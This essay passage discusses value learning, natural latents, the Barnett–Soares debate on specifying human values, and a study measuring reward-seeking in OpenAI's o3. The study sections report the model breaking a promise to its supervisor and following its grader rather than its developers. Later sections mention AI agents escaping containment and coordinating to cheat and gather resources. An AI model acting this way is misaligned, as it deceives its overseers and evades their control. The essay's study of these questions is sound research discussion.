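If translation is partly a matter of values, it may not be a separate problem from value learning. A reply to the forum post *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* argued that any method good enough to infer people's goals would probably deal with ontology identification along the way. This seems right about carbon-14, since a machine that understood why people wanted diamonds could work out the answer. The argument is less convincing for a machine that learns from labelled examples and then changes its world-model, because what it learned has to survive the change too. Pärnpuu argued that translation is instead a family of problems, some about a model becoming more or less detailed and others about a change of context,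 and that they need different solutions.

### Goals that survive new physics

People have continued to care about their friends and furniture through several revolutions in physics, and de Blanc thought researchers should find out how. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) offered an answer in *Embedded Agency*. They suggested that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. Since people do not define their values in terms of particles, they can keep those values when their account of particles changes.

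This is a good reply to the diamond machine as described. Jewellers valued diamonds long before anybody knew about carbon bonds, and nuclear physics gave them no reason to stop. The machine got into trouble because its programmers tied the goal to the lowest level of its model. Had they tied it to a high-level concept of diamond, the discovery of nuclei would only have added detail to the model.

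But high-level concepts change too. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, and who then loses her faith. She may go on helping them for other reasons, but she has to work out which goals to keep. No discovery about particles caused this crisis. Demski and Garrabrant say in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens to values if the high level shifts radically.

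The reply also assumes that the machine has the right high-level concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls this difficulty the "pointers problem", which arises because human values take latent variables in people's own world-models as inputs. A latent variable is something not directly observed that a model uses to explain observations, as a doctor uses an infection to explain both a fever and a cough. A machine with a different model might explain the same observations with different latent variables.

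*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one agent to another. The agents, Alice and Bob, could be a person and a machine, or the users of an old theory and a new one. The theorem assumes that they assign the same probabilities to some pair of observations, and that each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two observations, so once its value is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if she could work out its value from either observation alone.

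Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Measuring either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature of both, and once Alice knows it, the detailed motion in one region gives her almost no information about the other. Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature but can explain everything the two regions have in common. Both regions carry information about the temperature, so whatever he uses to explain their connection must carry it too. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use either observation itself as his latent variable, so Alice's concept is guaranteed to carry over to his model only if she can determine it from each observation alone.

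The theorem still holds approximately when the variables only approximately meet these conditions. In one worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The first result is almost predictable from the second batch, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result remain once the coin's bias is known.

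Many useful concepts fail the test. For example, the heights of two sisters are related, and their parents' genes explain part of the connection, but nobody can infer those genes from one sister's height. Wentworth and Lorell say that a suitable variable does not always exist. But they point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain many human concepts, which suggests that different minds often settle on similar concepts.

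The theorem is also hard to apply to a change of world-model, because it assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions, and an agent usually changes its model to get better ones. The predictions need to agree only about the two observations in question, and old and new physics agree very closely about the temperature of a bath. But Wentworth and Lorell have no general guarantee for predictions that agree only approximately. Their theorem also shows that a translation exists without showing how to find it.

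*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies what a usable translation would require. It discusses an experiment in which people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, though the hand was only in front of it. A machine that knew what the people believed could attribute their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré treat a person's values as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. They show that a machine can infer those values from its own features if the observations are varied enough and a linear map turns the machine's features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs. Their suggestion for building such a system in practice is preliminary.

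No one has proved that the things people value most meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. Diamond probably does, since any two chips of a stone reveal the same crystal structure. An inner life is a much harder case. If neither a figure's face nor its voice reveals whether it has one, a machine could predict both perfectly with a model that contains no information about whether the figure is a person or a doll.

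## Language models as a test of the argument

When Soares wrote his paper, nobody could expect a machine to give a sensible answer when asked whether a smiling doll was as good as a happy person. By 2023, people could put that question to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that year that MIRI should therefore revise its view of part of the problem, and Soares disagreed at length.

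### Barnett's claim

Barnett claimed that value specification had proved easier than MIRI had suggested. Value specification means producing a function that ranks outcomes as people would, whether or not any machine pursues it. He argued that GPT-4 can openly distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in its answers to people, about as well as an ordinary person can, at least when somebody describes the outcomes in words. He did not say that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand human values, and he asked readers not to interpret his argument that way.

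The word "openly" matters because a machine could understand exactly what people value and still lie about it or stay silent, and then nobody could use its understanding. If it answers honestly when asked, engineers could in principle use its answers as the score for another machine to maximise. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 itself cared about the outcomes it rated highly.

Barnett took his standard of success from an old story of Yudkowsky's, in which a man whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out, since the wish did not specify that she should be alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky argued that a complete wish would have to contain all the judgements the wisher would make. Barnett replied that an ordinary person already has those judgements, so a model that judges about as well as an ordinary person can supply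 what the wish lacked.

He also had evidence that MIRI had considered this part hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron, and that ends up flooding the room. He called the broom fairly realistic for a fictional AI. He also said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good process for learning values, and in connecting the machine's search for high-scoring actions to the result of that process.

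### Soares's replies

Soares answered that he had never thought understanding was the obstacle. The abstract of his paper already said that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. (That sentence is in the revised abstract. The 2015 abstract lacks it, though the introduction makes the same point.)

He also thought that Barnett was testing the wrong ability. A model may know what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but in his view the hard part of specifying value is singling out concepts that stay good when a powerful machine optimises for them. He meant that people's answers to moral dilemmas contain only a little of what goes into working out which futures are good, not that the task takes an unusually wise ethicist.

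A model that judges dilemmas well might still be dangerous to use as an optimization target. Suppose it judges 9,999 plans in 10,000 correctly, but rates the remaining one, which is terrible, above every good plan. Somebody who asks it to compare ten plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of encountering a terrible one. A machine that uses the same model to search a million plans will find about 100 terrible ones and choose one of them. Barnett considered it unreasonable to require a model to withstand such a search, because ordinary people would fail that test too.

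Soares estimated that choosing something worth optimising was less than a fifth of the problem. He thought most of the difficulty lay in making a powerful machine pursue any chosen goal at all.

He conceded that value learning is not all that hard if indirection works, meaning that engineers can point the machine at human judgement instead of describing what is good. But he thought it mattered a great deal whose judgement the machine consulted. If it consulted a language model's simulation of a person, small flaws in the simulated person's philosophical reasoning could lead to large differences in what the machine finally did, so he thought a careful human would be a much better target.

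Barnett replied that Soares was understating what GPT-4 could do. He argued that if ordinary people can identify concepts that are safe to optimise, GPT-4 nearly can too, and that if people can do so only indirectly, a model should be allowed the same help. He asked Soares to name something people can do that models will still be unable to do by, say, 2028.

Soares suggested training a model only on data up to 1990, or on data with everything written by the community around MIRI removed, and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the coming models to invent anything like the existing proposals for pointing a machine at what people would want after more thought. He called this only a tangential test of the ability he had in mind.

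Nobody appears to have published a result for this test. It can't be run on an ordinary model, whose training data includes the proposals, so it would require a capable model trained on a much smaller body of older text. If that model failed, it would be hard to tell whether the idea was too difficult for it or it had been trained on too little text.

### The 2015 paper supports each of them in part

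The paper clearly supports Soares's position on understanding. It opens with a machine tasked with curing cancer that might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Soares wrote that even a system smart enough to work out what its makers intended "is not compelled to act accordingly". He compared it to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and see nothing wrong with contraceptives.

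But the paper also lists ambiguity identification as an open problem, and says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person is "no easy task". Both problems are part of value specification. The machine that spends a week asking about wind before it asks about brains has not learned what people care about. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing about dolls, brains and weather is unlikely to make that mistake.

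Soares partly foresaw this. He thought that a machine with a good model of people might already have the answer if somebody asked the right question, and he expected the difficulty to be in designing the machine to use the answer in exactly the right way. People can ask GPT-4 the question just by typing it, so the part of the paper about asking has aged worst. GPT-4's conversations provide little evidence about how to use the answer to steer a very capable machine.

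The paper offers little support for Soares's later claim about where most of the difficulty lies. His sketch stipulates that the machine pursues the best-rated outcome, so the paper mostly takes for granted what he later called the larger part of the problem. The exceptions are a remark that engineers must deliberately build the machine to pursue what people intend, and a warning that it might remove its own learning mechanism. Barnett seems right that a reader in 2015 would have concluded that specifying values was a major obstacle, and that the same reader should now think it a smaller one.

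### What people would want on reflection

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". The term can mean what people say they value when asked, which GPT-4 can reproduce fairly well, or what they would conclude if they knew much more and had a long time to think. Yudkowsky called a goal of the second kind "coherent extrapolated volition", and nobody can determine it just from the answers people give today.

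Barnett replied that MIRI itself had advised against starting there. It had recommended building machines for limited tasks first, and had said it would still be hard to tell such a machine what counts as finishing a task safely. He thought GPT-4 was real progress on this problem, because it generally does what people mean and can ask when an instruction is unclear.

The 2015 paper makes a similar distinction. A machine that does what its operators mean may be enough for a concrete goal such as "cure cancer and then await instruction", but it may not be enough when the operators don't know what they want and can only tell the machine to do what they would want with more knowledge and time. Soares mentions John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The machine would have to predict the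 equilibrium its operators would reach.

Simulating years of human thought in full would take a lot of computing, and Soares noted in a footnote that a very faithful simulation of a person might be sentient. A method that needs less computing is to search for moral arguments that would bring the operators to a stable view that they would later be glad to have reached. But this search selects arguments for their effect on people, and Soares warned that the most effective ones might cause a psychotic breakdown or a religious conversion, after which the person would sincerely approve of the change.

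In ordinary life, an argument that persuades clever, sceptical people is often valid. But suppose the best valid argument on some question would persuade 90 readers in 100, and one of billions of other possible texts would persuade 99 by a trick. Persuasiveness has looked like a good sign of validity because nobody has come across that text, but a search for the most persuasive text would return it.

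The natural remedy, allowing only valid arguments, requires someone to say what makes a moral argument valid, which is much of what the machine was supposed to help with. Asking the operators to label arguments doesn't work either, because they have to read an argument to label it, and they will label an invalid one valid if it is extremely persuasive. This is worse than the problem of the dolls, where a person who saw the plan could at least say that she didn't mean dolls. Soares saw the same difficulty in asking a superintelligent machine for a convincing philosophy paper on consciousness.

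He therefore concedes less to Barnett than he seems to. If indirection works, value learning is fairly easy, but making indirection work requires either solving this problem or finding a way to consult people without searching for whatever will sway them.

Some researchers have more confidence in the models' own judgement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that choosing between the extrapolated volition of his company's model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be "a pretty close call", and that he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future systems. Nobody can yet run either extrapolation, so his preference is an informed guess.

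### What the grader rewards and what the developer wants

Barnett and Soares agreed that GPT-4's good answers did not show what goal it was pursuing. To find out, researchers need a case where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour, as they did when the coin was moved in CoinRun. For models that companies train by reinforcement learning, the obvious alternative to pursuing what the developers intend is pursuing the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

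*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a method for changing what a model believes about its grader and observing how it then behaves. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader.

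The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why the documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences. In an early trial with only one party, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. A model that learns only what the grader likes could likewise infer that users want the same thing. The documents also never show an AI acting on these preferences, because the model might just copy that behavior.

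Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
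|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed the grader rewarded finishing, the odds that it would break its promise were about 2 times higher for the early version and about 68 times higher for the late version. The pattern was similar in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the 87 per cent does not show that the documents made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The result is less alarming because the model became much more honest, but also more alarming because its honesty depended on who was asking for it.

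Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral weight, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four versions of o3 and 14 kinds of coding task, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whether the grader was pitted against users, the leadership or an invented European law. The averages changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the model was probably not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

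In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version of the model can state what its developers want but does something else. This is close to what Soares described in 2015. The model recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It reasons that the grader runs tests on the code, promises not to use the tool, and then uses it.

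The result also bears less directly on Barnett's claim, because his proposal relies on a model giving its honest judgement when asked. In another selected transcript, a model choosing between the grader and users says it should choose users because graders will reward that. If a model answers moral questions the same way, its answers indicate what it thinks will score well. Those answers may match good judgement nearly all the time, and people would have trouble noticing when they did not.

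Results from two models that Redwood Research, a safety group, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests give some reason to trust the measurement. The model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The method was less reliable with a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

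The study covers one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked well, and they could not rule out that the extra training changed more than the beliefs they targeted. The method also does not show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and its results are no evidence that the late version was hostile to anybody.

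### The argument in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's position has become starker since the exchange. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) wrote that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". The following month, Soares and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die".

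The next day, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had happened since the book came out. It described AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents are evidence that developers could not reliably make their systems do what they intended, but weaker evidence that such systems will want something that leads to everyone's death.

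Barnett returned to the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two colleagues at the company Mechanize. Barnett and colleagues complained that Soares and Yudkowsky had not predicted how easily developers could make capable language models behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along. In their book, Soares and Yudkowsky discount a model's friendliness because its makers trained it to sound friendly, and because many different goals could produce friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answered that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

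This is a fair complaint about a theory that treats good behaviour as no evidence at all. The comparison with the coworker is less convincing after the o3 study, which found specific evidence that some good behaviour depended on what the model believed about its grader. The study also shows that the dispute can involve falsifiable claims. Højmark and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to make o3 follow the grader more, and finding no increase would have counted against them. But their prediction was much more modest than the book's.

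Barnett and colleagues also criticized the comparison between AI training and evolution. Soares had used it in 2015, with contraceptives as an example, and the book uses it to argue that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict. The critics claimed instead that "you do get what you train for." Natural selection can only change genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They argued that gradient descent is more like a child's upbringing, and that people brought up to think lending at interest is wrong generally do come to think so.

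This seems a good objection to the claim about unpredictability. It does not refute the smaller point Soares made in 2015, that someone can understand a purpose without adopting it, because a single example is enough to prove that. The o3 result is a problem for both sides because it was predictable but still not what the developers wanted. The training rewarded whatever the grader scored highly, and the model came to follow the grader, so in a sense OpenAI got what it trained for.

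Barnett and colleagues propose the usual remedy for new technology, in which companies release a system, see what goes wrong and fix it. Barnett and colleagues credit this process with making models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, which would leave time for corrections. Soares gave a reason for doubt in 2015, when he wrote that a machine may pass every test if it knows that its operators are watching and that they disapprove of its preferences. The o3 study suggests a less dramatic version of this worry. If a correction mainly teaches a model what the grader now rewards, the model will behave better wherever it expects a grader, but perhaps not elsewhere.

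Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, questioned whether the machine's values need to be right in the first place. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he disputed one of the book's central claims, arguing that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". If he is right, nobody has to specify what is good so well that the specification survives a search through every possible future. Developers need only a machine that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. That standard is much easier to meet, though the late version of o3 failed to meet it on a coding task with one promise to keep.
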